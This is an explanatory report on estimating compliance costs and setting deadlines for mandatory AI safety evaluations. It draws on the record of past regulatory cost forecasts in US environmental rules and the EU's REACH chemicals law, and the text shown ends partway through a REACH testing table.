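# Setting Compliance Deadlines and Cost Assumptions for Mandatory AI Safety Evaluations

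## How regulators estimate compliance costs and set deadlines

A mandatory safety evaluation is a structured test that the law requires a firm to carry out or commission to judge how risky a product is. Governments have long required testing of chemicals, medical devices and railway equipment. Some now require it for artificial intelligence (AI), where an evaluation examines what a system can do or how it behaves. Before a requirement takes effect, officials have to forecast what the testing will cost and how long firms need to prepare. The cost forecast goes into the official case for the rule, usually called an impact assessment. Officials use the time forecast to set the compliance deadline, the date from which the requirement applies.

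An ex ante estimate is a forecast of a rule's cost made before the rule applies, and the ex post cost is measured after firms have complied. Past estimates have been both too high and too low. Such errors are easy to make because a few inputs drive the total, and officials have to guess several of them. Cost and deadline forecasts also affect each other, because a tight deadline raises the price of testing and a shortage of testers delays the deadline.

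### The cost formula

The official methods of Australia and the EU both multiply a price by a quantity. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) tells officials to take the hours a task needs, multiply by the hourly cost of staff, and multiply again by how often staff perform the task and how many businesses must do so, as PM&C's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) has the same equation at its core and subtracts the cost of any obligation that the new law removes. For safety evaluations the calculation looks like this:

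Total cost = firms covered × products per firm × assessments per product × (unit cost − baseline) + set-up costs + regulator's costs

The unit cost is the price of one assessment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, a list of what an assessment requires. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the list includes technical and legal expertise, knowledge of the setting in which people use the system, data and computing. The baseline is what firms would have spent on the same work without the rule. PM&C reasons that if airports already put up perimeter fences as normal practice, a law requiring fences may add no burden. Firms incur set-up costs, such as reading the law and writing procedures, only once. The regulator's own costs include issuing guidance, carrying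 out inspections and handling applications.

Take an invented law that covers 200 firms with three AI models each and requires one assessment of every model every year. An assessment costs $100,000. Firms already spend $40,000 per model on comparable tests, so the rule adds $60,000. Each firm spends another $50,000 once on set-up, and the regulator spends $4 million a year. The 600 assessments then add $36 million a year, set-up adds $10 million, and the first-year total is $50 million. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

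| Input changed | Added testing cost per year | First-year total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36 million | $50 million |
| Nine products per firm instead of three | $108 million | $122 million |
| Baseline of $80,000 instead of $40,000 | $12 million | $26 million |
| Unit cost of $150,000 instead of $100,000 | $66 million | $80 million |

The product count changes the total most here, and it can triple without any firm doing anything new if the law counts each customised version of a model as a separate product. In the last row, a 50% rise in the price of an assessment raised the added testing cost by 83% because the baseline stayed at $40,000. If the analyst had instead expressed the baseline as a share, with firms already doing 40% of the work, the added cost would have risen by 50%, to $54 million. Both methods are defensible, but readers can't tell from the total alone which one the analyst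 chose.

OECD (2014), in guidance for governments on assessing compliance costs, warns that the risk of a large error is often much greater in the number of regulated parties than in the cost to each. For example, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, modelled possible AI rules for the UK's digital ministry, including a scenario close to the EU AI Act. One commercial database counted 1,506 British AI firms, and another, which classified AI businesses differently, counted 3,741. The ministry preferred the lower count. The higher one would have multiplied the estimated compliance cost by about 2.5, with everything else held equal.

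The baseline mattered less in that model, but it still made a large difference. Frontier Economics estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost £26,345 per product, then halved that figure on the assumption that earlier laws, such as data-protection rules, had left AI firms half prepared. A conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, added £20,734 for small and medium-sized firms, bringing the total to £33,906 per product. Without the halving, the total would have been about £47,000, or 39% more. Frontier Economics also assumed the number of products instead of counting them. It used two types of AI product for a small firm, five for a medium one and ten for a large one, figures that it agreed with the ministry and thought consistent with its interviews.

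A baseline should also project what would happen in the future without the rule. The Commission gives the example of cars: a 10% gain in fuel efficiency cuts emissions by about 10% if total mileage stays flat, but does not cut them if mileage grows by 20%. If firms in the invented example were going to raise their own testing from $40,000 to $80,000 per model within a few years anyway, the rule's annual testing cost would fall from $36 million to $12 million over the same period. No formula settles the harder question of how to treat testing that firms add because they expect a law. An analyst who puts that spending in the baseline makes the law look cheaper than it is.

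Officials can also report one set of assumptions as several different totals. The invented rule costs $50 million in its first year. Spreading the set-up cost over ten years, Australia's default period, gives an average of $41 million a year. PM&C's burden figure covers businesses, community organisations and individuals. It excludes government costs, which are reported elsewhere in the analysis, and this lowers the figure to $37 million. PM&C also wants a single most likely figure, and if officials supply a range instead, the government's reviewers use the midpoint. The range in the table has a midpoint of $74 million, about 50% more than the best guess.

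The OECD considers the regulator's own costs fairly easy to estimate, since a ministry normally has to cost new functions anyway when it asks for a budget. The Commission finds them hard to estimate because national authorities will enforce the laws it proposes and have not yet decided how. Fees add a risk of double counting. If the regulator in the example recovers its $4 million by charging firms, an analyst who adds the fees to the regulator's budget counts the same money twice. The OECD recommends reporting the full cost of administration, showing the fees separately, and stating the net cost to the government.

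The formula leaves out two large items: the cost of fixing problems that tests find, and the effect of firms leaving the market. Fixing a product may cost far more than testing it. In the Commission's example of an air-quality law, keeping a register of emissions is an administrative cost, while fitting filters to meet the limit is an adjustment cost. A law that only requires firms to run evaluations and report the results therefore needs a different estimate from one that sets a pass mark. To model exit, Frontier Economics assumed that a firm passes half of its compliance cost on to customers and leaves the market if the rest exceeds 10% of revenue. On these assumptions, a small firm with two high-risk products would face costs of £67,812, absorb £33,906, and leave if its revenue were below about £339,000. Each exit lowers the total compliance cost, so a falling total is weak evidence by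 itself that a rule is cheap.

### Forecasting the time

The time forecast also has a formula, but it works more like a building schedule than a sum. Someone first has to write the standard that defines a passing test. An accrediting body then has to check that would-be assessors are competent to apply it. Firms have to do their own work, such as preparing documents, running internal tests and fixing faults, and then wait for an assessor.

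The wait for an assessment is the easiest part of a compliance timeline to underestimate. Suppose 600 models each need one assessment, and eight accredited assessors can each complete 25 a year. Together they complete 200 a year, so they need three years to assess every model. If a quarter of the models fail and need a second attempt, the total rises to 750 assessments, which take three years and nine months. If firms release 100 new models a year, the backlog shrinks by only 100 a year and takes six years to clear, and if they release 200 a year, it never clears.

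If the standard takes 18 months, accreditation takes nine and the queue for assessors takes 36, the last firm finishes after 63 months, or five years and three months. Accreditation cannot start earlier, because the accrediting body needs the standard to check assessors against. Firms' own work, assumed to take eight months, can start as soon as the standard appears, so it runs alongside accreditation and does not add to the total. Helping firms prepare twice as fast would therefore save no time, but four more assessors would cut the queue from three years to two.

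NTIA quotes a proposal that regulation set a minimum duration for evaluating frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) before release, including a minimum period of access for outside researchers. A minimum duration protects the quality of the evaluation and limits how many models an assessor can handle in a year.

The cost example is also flawed because it assumed that firms would buy 600 assessments a year, when eight assessors can sell only 200. In the first year, the added testing cost would be closer to $12 million than $36 million, and firms would bear the difference as delays, higher prices or both. The OECD notes that a rule that sharply increases demand for a product will raise its price when supply is slow to expand, and that in the extreme case firms may be unable to comply by the deadline. Firms also turn to outside specialists when they face heavy obligations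 at short notice, which strains capacity further. Prices may later fall as a specialist service becomes routine, so an estimate based on first-year prices can be too high for the tenth year.

PM&C counts delay as a separate cost, but only while a business is waiting for government action. In its example, a firm waits six months for approval to sell a product. If the firm could have started trading on the day it applied, the cost is six months of lost sales. If it would have needed four of those months to get ready anyway, the cost is two months of lost sales. On a literal reading, time spent in a queue for a private assessor would not count.

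### Kinds of deadline

The simplest deadline is a fixed date on which the duty begins for everyone. It is easy to understand and plan around, but it applies whether or not the standard and the assessors are ready. A staged deadline phases firms in by size or risk. If assessors can complete 200 assessments a year, a law could require assessment of the 200 riskiest models in the first year, the next 200 in the second and the rest in the third, so that no firm would miss its deadline while waiting for an assessor. The drawbacks are that lawmakers must rank the models before anyone has tested them, and that the last group goes untested for longest.

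A conditional deadline depends on an event. For example, the duty might begin twelve months after the regulator publishes the standard, or once twelve assessors are accredited. This protects against delays in the earlier steps, but firms cannot know the date in advance, and whoever controls the event controls when the duty begins. An industry-led committee can postpone its members' own obligations by writing the standard slowly, which is a reason to set a final date as well.

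A waiver lets a regulator extend the deadline for particular firms. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules, allowed waivers in its own guidance on how agencies should analyse those rules. The guidance covered final rules submitted after 31 December 2004. OMB (2003) asked agencies to comply sooner where practicable, but let them request waivers case by case if the dates were impractical. Waivers suit a rule that is harder for some firms to meet than for others. They take staff time to decide, and if the same queue delayed 200 firms, the regulator would have to decide 200 requests to achieve what one general extension would. Finally, under a grace period, the duty applies from one date and penalties begin at a later one.

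OMB's *Circular A-4* lists different compliance dates among the alternatives an agency should consider, so officials are supposed to compare possible dates rather than pick one at the end.

### Dates that are too early or too late

Suppose the invented law gives firms two years from the day the eight assessors open for business. By the deadline, they have assessed 400 models and 200 are still waiting, including some from firms that applied on the first day. The regulator can enforce the date, in which case firms withdraw products that may be safe. It can accept something quicker than a real assessment, which leads to paper compliance, where firms submit documents in the right form with little testing behind them. Or it can extend the date, which rewards firms that waited over those that paid for assessments early and gives both groups reason to doubt the next deadline. The EU changed the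 AI Act's dates for high-risk systems after the law was in force.

The harm from a late deadline is harder to notice. If the testing in the example would prevent $60 million of harm a year, each year of delay saves $40 million in testing and regulator's costs, for a net loss of $20 million. Tests also become outdated. On the schedule above, an assessor examines the last model more than three and a half years after the standard was completed. A test designed for systems that answer questions may reveal little about agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser.

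Officials probably face more pressure to set later deadlines than earlier ones. A firm that has to withdraw a product knows which deadline caused it and can complain to a minister. People harmed by an untested product during an extra year before the deadline will often never learn that an earlier date was possible.

### Who supplies the figures

Regulators get most of their information from parties with a stake in the rule. Firms know their own costs best, but the OECD notes that they have a clear incentive to overstate them, because a government is less likely to proceed with a rule that looks expensive. Groups that campaign for a rule may understate its cost or overstate its benefits. Assessors, who would sell the evaluations, have reason to promise low prices and ample capacity before the law passes.

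Regulators also have an interest in the estimate, and it tends to affect the baseline. An official who wants the rule may, consciously or not, overestimate how much firms already do, which makes the added cost look small. The OECD observes that consultation can have the same effect, because the businesses that talk to government disproportionately have the best practices. In the British model, the ministry that commissioned the work also supplied the shares of firms that would count as high-risk, from 0% in low-risk sectors to 40% in high-risk ones.

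Cost claims that seem to conflict are sometimes compatible. NTIA records that a technology arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group called the costs modest relative to the overall cost of development. A $300,000 audit fits both descriptions, because it is trivial for a developer that spends $100 million on a model but ruinous for a firm with $1 million in revenue. When assessing such claims, it therefore helps to know which firms the law covers.

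The OECD advises officials to seek several sources, check the component parts of any estimate, and publish their data and assumptions. Checking the components is probably the most useful of these steps. A lobby group can keep defending a large total, but once it has to state the hours, the wage and the number of products behind it, a competitor or an assessor can identify which figure is wrong.

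## How accurate past cost estimates have been

To check a cost estimate made before a rule takes effect, researchers must compare it with the actual cost afterward, for the same firms and the same kinds of spending. For the few rules with both figures, most of them American environmental and workplace rules, officials overestimated the total cost more often than they underestimated it. This does not show that their forecasts were biased, and nearly all of these rules required firms to reduce pollution or other hazards, not to run tests.

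### What the comparisons found

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examines 25 rules for which a regulator had forecast the cost and someone, usually an academic or independent analyst, had later estimated the actual cost in some detail. Eighteen of the rules came from two US federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California, and three from other countries. The paper counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's own error range or within 25% of its point estimate.

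Regulators overestimated total cost for 12 rules, underestimated it for two and were about right for five. For the other six, the evidence did not allow a verdict. (The paper's abstract puts the underestimates at six, but its results table and its rule-by-rule appendix both have two. Six is the count for unit cost.)

Harrington and colleagues also looked separately at unit cost and quantity, which together determine a rule's total cost. Unit cost usually means the cost of removing a given amount of pollution, and quantity means how much pollution the rule removed. Regulators overestimated unit cost for 12 rules, underestimated it for six and were about right for seven. They overestimated quantity for nine rules and underestimated it for four. A lower total cost than forecast is therefore not always good news, the researchers note, because some rules cost less only by achieving less.

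At the two federal agencies, six unit-cost forecasts were too high and six were too low. Overestimates outnumbered underestimates overall only because of the seven state and foreign rules, where six forecasts were too high. Four of those six rules used tradable permits or road charges, which let people choose the cheapest way to respond.

Resources for the Future, the research institute that published the 1999 paper, later sponsored nine new case studies. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, drew 34 comparisons from them, 12 on costs and 22 on benefits or effectiveness. Agencies had overestimated costs in ten of the 12 and underestimated them in two, and no cost forecast came within 25% of the actual figure. The ten overestimates come from only three programmes, so they don't clearly make this result stronger than the 1999 paper's. Five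 concern efficiency standards for household appliances, four concern one federal loan fund for sewage treatment, counted once for each of four states, and one concerns protected habitat. Counted by programme, agencies overestimated costs in three cases and underestimated them in two.

In the most recent and most cautious review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and scored each study on the quality of its data and methods. They could judge EPA's estimates of total cost for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and been about right on the third. For unit cost, they found four likely overestimates and two likely underestimates, though these findings often applied to only some of the firms covered. They declined to draw any general conclusion about whether EPA tends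 to overestimate or underestimate costs.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011), a paper by an EPA economist, covers several older reviews. OMB's 2005 review had the largest sample and the most evenly split results, though nine of its cases came from Harrington's group. A British review covered eight rules.

| Review | Forecasts examined | Too high | Too low | About right | Unclear |
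|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, unit cost | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| OMB's 2005 review | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| British review, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, costs | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, total cost | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Fraas and colleagues, unit cost | 13 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

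The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some rules twice. A Dutch comparison of eight environmental rules shows that forecasts can be much more accurate. The combined forecast of about €12 billion was only 13% above the later figure. Simpson reports that other researchers credited this accuracy to unusually good national statistics.

### Why the forecasts missed

The best-known explanation for overestimates is unforeseen innovation. Regulators often have to show that firms can comply, so they base their estimates on existing technology, and firms then find something cheaper. In 1974 OSHA forecast the cost of limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make PVC plastic. Within a year of the rule, industry had commercialised a better process for stripping the chemical out, and direct costs came to 20–25% of the forecast.

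Regulators can also underestimate costs when they expect innovation that doesn't happen. In its 2010 rule on renewable fuels, EPA expected large volumes of cheap ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but producers never reached that scale. Morgenstern reports that in 2013, the price of the credits fuel companies use to comply exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%. Credit prices are an upper bound on the true cost and probably included some speculation, but average prices were also well above the estimate.

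Fraas and colleagues found that baseline errors were even more common than neglected innovation, affecting eight of their 13 rules compared with six. For example, before EPA limited toxic emissions from car painting, several manufacturers were already working with suppliers on cleaner paints. EPA underestimated how far that work had gone and expected most plants to install expensive equipment to treat their exhaust. For sulphur dioxide from power stations, forecasters missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

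Incomplete compliance can make a forecast of total cost too high even when the predicted cost per plant is correct. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million, but only 60 comply. Those plants each spend $200,000 as predicted, but the total is $12 million, so the forecast was 67% too high. Similarly, industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 coke oven rule, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) identifies incomplete implementation as the main reason that regulators overestimated both costs and benefits. It adds that OSHA's analysts have to assume full compliance, which builds this error into their estimates.

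Rules also change after officials have estimated their cost. Agencies often propose a strict version and soften it in response to comments, sometimes days before publication and without asking their economists to redo the figures. An earlier study found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 EPA rules it examined. Harrington and colleagues believe that many final estimates miss such changes, though they had only anecdotal evidence. Later changes can also raise costs. EPA's 1988 estimate for phasing out CFCs, the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, was probably too low in part because governments later agreed to a faster schedule.

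Some estimates are maximum figures that readers mistake for best guesses. The EPA office that limited industrial water pollution routinely aimed for an upper bound, since an underestimate could embarrass the agency or weaken the rule in court. An agency can also produce a maximum unintentionally by pricing one technology and letting firms use any other, because firms will choose the priced technology only when nothing cheaper works. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected, because a firm will complain about a cost estimate that is far too low, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is far too high.

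These causes can offset one another, so a forecast's total may be accurate even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Under ten of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, firms complied in a way EPA had not expected. In the early years of the sulphur dioxide programme, power companies traded permits with each other less than EPA had assumed, but total costs still fell within or close to EPA's estimated range.

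### Why frequent overestimates do not prove bias

A forecasting method is biased if its errors do not average to zero. The usual evidence for bias is that most forecasts were too high and that the average ratio of forecast to actual cost was above one. Simpson argues that neither finding establishes bias.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can make an agency seem to overestimate costs even when its forecasts are right on average. If an agency forecasts a cost of 100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the forecast equals the average actual cost. But the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.67, and their mean is 1.33, which seems to show that the agency overestimates by a third. The distortion grows as the low outcome approaches zero. If the actual cost is equally likely to be 10 or 190, the average is still 100, but the mean ratio is about 5.3. Dividing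 actual cost by forecast cost instead avoids the distortion, and the mean ratio is exactly 1 in both examples.

Overestimates could outnumber underestimates because costs are skewed. Suppose a type of rule costs 60 four times out of five and 260 the fifth time. The average is 100, so an agency that always forecasts 100 is unbiased but overestimates 80% of the time. Regulatory costs are probably skewed this way because total cost is unit cost multiplied by quantity, and occasionally both are high. In Simpson's simplest example, unit cost and quantity are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and about 60% of total costs fall below the average.

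Skewness of that size would not explain the whole record. With the 25% margin, about 61% of the misses in Simpson's example are overestimates, whereas 12 of the 14 clear misses on total cost in Harrington's sample were overestimates. A more skewed distribution could produce that result, but it would also have to produce an occasional very large underestimate. Harrington's group found none, as the two rules whose total cost regulators had underestimated were both comparatively small. However, a sample of 19 classified rules could easily contain no very large underestimates even if they happen regularly, and the renewable fuel rule may be one.

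Simpson also tested for bias directly by fitting a straight line to actual costs against forecast costs. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Only 18 rules had usable totals for both costs, eight of them Dutch and one from EPA. The fitted line had an intercept of −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084), both statistically indistinguishable from the unbiased values. However, a 95% interval for the slope runs from roughly 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are also compatible with expensive rules costing a fifth less than forecast. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautions that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

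The test therefore doesn't settle whether the forecasts were biased, but it does show how widely they varied. In those 18 cases, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost (a ratio of 0.207) to about 11 times the actual cost (a ratio of 11.2). For someone planning a single rule, errors of that size matter more than whether the average is slightly off. Discounting every estimate would push the worst underestimates even further below the actual cost.

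### Which rules get studied, and whose figures

Researchers study the rules they can find data on, and those are not typical. Half of the 28 studies in the review by Fraas and colleagues concern two emissions programmes for power stations, because power companies must report detailed data on each plant. Eight of Harrington's 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, although these were a tiny share of all regulation. Agencies had overestimated the cost of at least seven of those eight, and the researchers worried that they might have selected rules especially prone to overestimation. Morgenstern's project was meant to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, but data problems made that infeasible. The institute instead chose most of its cases through competitions judged partly on originality.

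Selection may also hide overestimates, because nobody can measure the actual cost of a rule that a government abandoned over a high forecast. If officials tend to drop rules with inflated estimates and adopt those with low ones, underestimates should make up a larger share of the forecasts for adopted rules than of all forecasts.

Most of the figures behind cost estimates come from regulated firms, whether the estimates are made before or after the rule. EPA has gathered cost data through trade associations, and its contractors have hired former industry employees to make estimates. Industry forecasts tend to be less accurate than the government's. For sulphur dioxide, early industry estimates reached $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. A 1997 review that Simpson summarises found that industry forecasts were too high for all 12 rules it covered, and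 more than double the later cost for 11. Some of this overestimation is strategic, but a firm's analyst may also quote an off-the-shelf solution because paying engineers to look for a better one makes little sense before the rule is final.

After a rule takes effect, firms often treat their actual spending as confidential, and even full accounts might not show how much of that spending the rule caused. Harrington and Morgenstern give the example of electronic fuel injection, which spread through the car industry in the 1980s. It reduced emissions, but fuel-economy rules or ordinary competition might have led manufacturers to adopt it anyway, so analysts still disagreed about how much of its cost to attribute to clean-air law. Other ex post estimates use limited evidence. The study of EPA's locomotive standards relied mainly on one industry expert, and the study of car painting surveyed nine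 plants. The gap between the estimates made before and after a rule may therefore partly reflect errors in the later one.

### From pollution equipment to testing

The case for expecting overestimates is weaker for mandated testing than for pollution control. A pollution rule typically sets a limit and lets firms choose how to meet it, and much of the unexpected saving came from that choice. A testing rule may prescribe the work itself, including the method, the number of repetitions and the independence of the assessor, which leaves firms less room to substitute something cheaper. Much of the cost is also skilled labour, which has no obvious cheaper substitute comparable to the chemical process that cut the cost of complying with the vinyl chloride rule. Automated tests could bring similar savings, but only if the law accepts them.

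A firm may install a filter once and use it for years, but it may have to repeat an evaluation for every new version of a product, with several runs (complete passes through the test) each time. Suppose an analyst budgets $30,000 a year for three runs at $10,000 each on one version. If the final guidance requires five runs and the firm releases two versions, the bill is $100,000, even though the price per run is the same. Estimates can assume too many repetitions or too few, but early ones are likely to leave out repetitions that nobody has yet specified.

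Several causes of past overestimates apply to AI evaluations with little change. Firms may already run more tests than the regulator knows about, some may not comply, and legislators may narrow the duty after officials have estimated its cost. Firms can also share costs across products. Car makers spent less than EPA expected partly because they negotiated new paints for the whole company instead of plant by plant, and an AI developer could similarly save by building one set of tests for all its models. If a government builds testing facilities itself, the better comparison is public investment, where cost overruns are common. An agency and its contractors share an interest in not publicizing rising costs, whereas firms have good reason to protest when a regulator underestimates theirs.

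EPA's 1992 programme of enhanced vehicle inspections is the closest to mandated testing of the rules in these reviews. States test cars' emissions, and owners repair the cars that fail. EPA's forecast assumed a nationwide programme covering 56 million vehicles. Harrington and colleagues could not judge the total cost because only four states had started a programme by the time they wrote. But they concluded that EPA had underestimated the unit cost and overestimated how much pollution the programme would remove. The programme started well after its original deadline, but the extra time did not bring the unit cost down to the forecast.

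The evidence on costs comes from Arizona, where EPA's estimates were wrong for several reasons. Fraas and colleagues recount that drivers waited longer than EPA had assumed, repairs were less effective and less durable, and owners saved much less on fuel. Fewer cars failed than forecast, partly because Arizona had relaxed its programme. Most of these errors concern what happened around the test or after a car failed it, so they provide little evidence of whether EPA estimated the price of an inspection correctly. The EU's chemicals law is a more direct comparison because it obliges firms to test substances and report the results.

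## EU chemicals testing under REACH

REACH, the EU's law on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, was adopted in 2006 and came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must send safety data on it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in a registration dossier. It cannot sell the chemical without a registration. The law mainly targeted the roughly 100,000 chemicals on the European market before 1981, which public authorities had been assessing very slowly. According to the European Commission's second review of the law, *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), only 20% of these chemicals had enough public data for even a first screening of their risks.

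The data companies must supply depends mainly on volume. A chemical sold in small amounts needs fairly simple tests, such as whether it irritates the skin. From 100 tonnes a year, companies also need long animal studies, including studies of fertility and unborn young. Gilbert (2011) reported in *Nature* that a study over several generations of rats can cost up to €2 million.

Companies must first collect existing data, and those registering the same chemical must share that data and the cost of any new test. They can fill some gaps without testing. One method, called read-across, applies the results for one chemical to another with a similar structure. Another uses computer models to predict toxicity from a molecule's structure.

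Chemicals already on the market had three registration deadlines. Companies had to register anything they sold at 1,000 tonnes or more a year by 1 December 2010. That date also applied from one tonne a year for chemicals known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and from 100 tonnes for those known to be most toxic to aquatic life. The deadline for other chemicals was 31 May 2013 at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and 31 May 2018 at 1 to 100 tonnes. Companies needed ECHA's approval before starting a long animal study, so the dossier they submitted by the deadline could contain a proposal for the study instead of its results.

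### The official forecast

The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) put the direct cost of REACH to industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years. This included €1.25 billion for testing, €500 million for preparing registrations, €300 million for ECHA's fees and €250 million for the safety data sheets that suppliers give their customers. Savings on new chemicals sold in very small amounts offset the €100 million cost of procedures for authorising the most dangerous chemicals. Official estimates at the time put the number of chemicals at about 30,000.

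The European Commission (2003) announced that REACH's direct costs would be over €10 billion lower than under the draft it had published for consultation a few months earlier, because it had cut the requirements. Among other changes, it exempted polymers and reduced the tests for chemicals sold at 1 to 10 tonnes.

The rest depended heavily on computer prediction. The Commission assumed that regulators would validate and accept the models in time, and warned that slower progress could add €0.9 billion. An earlier study had found that EU laboratories could do only 25–30% of the testing. The Commission answered that the study predated the lighter requirements, that laboratories elsewhere could do some of the work and that firms could invest in new ones, so the risk seemed manageable.

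### The pre-registration flood

To use the staged deadlines, companies first had to pre-register their chemicals by sending ECHA brief details of each between 1 June and 1 December 2008. ECHA (2008) published a forecast of over 180,000 pre-registrations, covering about 30,000 chemicals and 40,000 intermediates (substances made only to be turned into others). It received about 15 times that number, with about 2.75 million pre-registrations from 65,000 companies, according to an agency announcement in ChemNet's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008).

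Chemistry World's *Flood of pre-registrations expected for 1 December deadline* (2008) reported that the total had reached 1.8 million pre-registrations by 25 November. Most of the information arrived at the end. ECHA had hired 200 staff to handle about 200,000 files. A British industry helpdesk told Chemistry World that summer to expect 500,000 to 1 million, which was closer but still far too low. ECHA's tool for submitting up to 500 chemicals at once did not work until 22 July, seven weeks into the six-month window.

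Officials had misjudged how companies would behave. Pre-registering took little effort, while a chemical that nobody pre-registered had to leave the market. Some distributors therefore pre-registered the EU's entire inventory of about 100,000 existing chemicals, and many other firms pre-registered more than they needed to protect their business. Companies were also unsure which chemicals the law covered, and officials had underestimated imports. The large number of pre-registrations was a poor predictor of how many chemicals companies would eventually register, but it helped persuade two critics that the official cost forecast was far too low.

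### The critics' forecast and ECHA's reply

In August 2009 the toxicologist Thomas Hartung and the consultant chemist Costanza Rovida predicted that REACH would require testing that would use 54 million animals and cost €9.5 billion. *Chemical regulators have overreached*, their commentary in *Nature*, called for a suspension of certain toxicity tests. Hartung directed a university centre for alternatives to animal testing, so he had a professional interest in the question.

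Rovida and Hartung's full study, *Re-evaluation of animal numbers and costs for in vivo tests* (2009), put the number of chemicals at 68,000 to 101,000 and based its forecast on the lower figure. The official estimate of 29,000 relied on data from before 1994. Rovida and Hartung added 97% for growth in the chemical industry and 18% for countries that had since joined the EU, and 29,000 × 1.97 × 1.18 is about 67,000. They described their other assumptions, such as the minimum number of animals per test, as the most optimistic available. Reproductive studies accounted for about 90% of the animals and 70% of the cost.

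ECHA responded a day after the commentary appeared, in *New study inaccurate on the number of test animals for REACH* (2009). It accepted the critics' prices for individual tests but disputed their numbers of chemicals and tests. ECHA saw no reason to think that the number of different chemicals grows in proportion to the tonnage the industry produces. It also objected that the critics expected new tests for 95–100% of chemicals, as if hardly any data existed, and assumed that 80% would need testing in a second species, although under the law that depends on the results in the first. ECHA stood by the earlier estimates of 9 million animals and €1.3 billion.

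Part of the dispute was about whether to count offspring born during reproductive studies. The critics' forecast became known as 20 times the official one because the Commission's first estimate, 2.6 million animals, left out these offspring. Including them gave the 9 million, so on the same count the forecasts differed by a factor of six. Denison (2009), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, also thought the new forecast was greatly exaggerated. Hartung and Rovida (2009) replied to both in *That which must not, can not be*.

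### What registration cost

By the last deadline, companies had registered nearly 22,000 chemicals in over 90,000 dossiers, according to *REACH Evaluation*. The official forecast of 30,000 chemicals was about a third too high, and the critics' lower estimate was about three times the actual number.

The European Commission estimates that the first two deadlines cost €2.3–2.6 billion, against a forecast of €1.7 billion, despite the smaller number of chemicals. The overrun came from the 2010 deadline, which cost €2.1 billion according to an industry survey, against a forecast of €1.15 billion in the same prices. The survey's range was €1.1–4.1 billion, so the forecast is just inside it.

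Unit costs for 2010 are hard to compare with the forecast because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of chemical. Companies registered 5,346 chemicals at a cost of €2.1 billion, or about €393,000 each. The forecast cost comes to €132,000 each if divided among all 8,700 or so chemicals that officials expected, or €329,000 each if divided among only the 3,500 that needed the full set of tests for large volumes. The actual unit cost was therefore somewhere between about 1.2 and 3 times the forecast.

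For the 2013 deadline, the average cost per chemical was €153,195, which was 21% below the forecast of €193,367. The average comes from a survey in which only 86 companies answered the cost questions. Costs varied widely, with most chemicals well below the average and a few far above it.

The European Commission attributes the overrun partly to costs that its 2003 estimate left out. Companies paid one another for access to existing studies and for running the groups that shared them. Money paid for an existing study is income for the firm that owns it, so the industry as a whole loses nothing. The Commission deducts such payments to reach the lower figure of €2.3 billion, but acknowledges in the same review that it has no information to quantify them. In 2003 the Commission had also costed joint registration as voluntary, and legislators then made it compulsory. Changes to rules after officials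 had costed them also distorted some of the American estimates.

Another study for the Commission put the cost of REACH at about €650 million a year between 2004 and 2014, which would be about €7 billion in total. Only 31 companies supplied figures, and the Commission considers the detailed registration estimates more reliable. When the Commission published its review, it did not yet know the actual cost of the 2018 deadline. Its new forecast was up to €1.36 billion, compared with the €876 million forecast in 2003. The €1.36 billion figure includes a worst case in which regulators did not accept computer prediction or read-across in time.

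### Why companies ran so few tests

Testing was supposed to be more than half the total cost, yet companies ran far fewer animal tests than anyone had forecast. The European Commission compares the 2003 forecast with the tests that companies had submitted by March 2016:

| Type of test | Forecast | Submitted | Proposals for further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin allergy, in animals | 10,293 | 1,517 | not required |
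| Eye irritation, in animals | 6,910 | 1,217 | not required |
| Genetic damage, in animals | 6,580 | 297 | not required |
| Genetic damage, without animals | 2,916 | 3,187 | not required |
| Repeated doses, in animals | 4,751 | 775 | 359 |
| Harm to unborn young, in animals | 2,893 | 369 | 467 |
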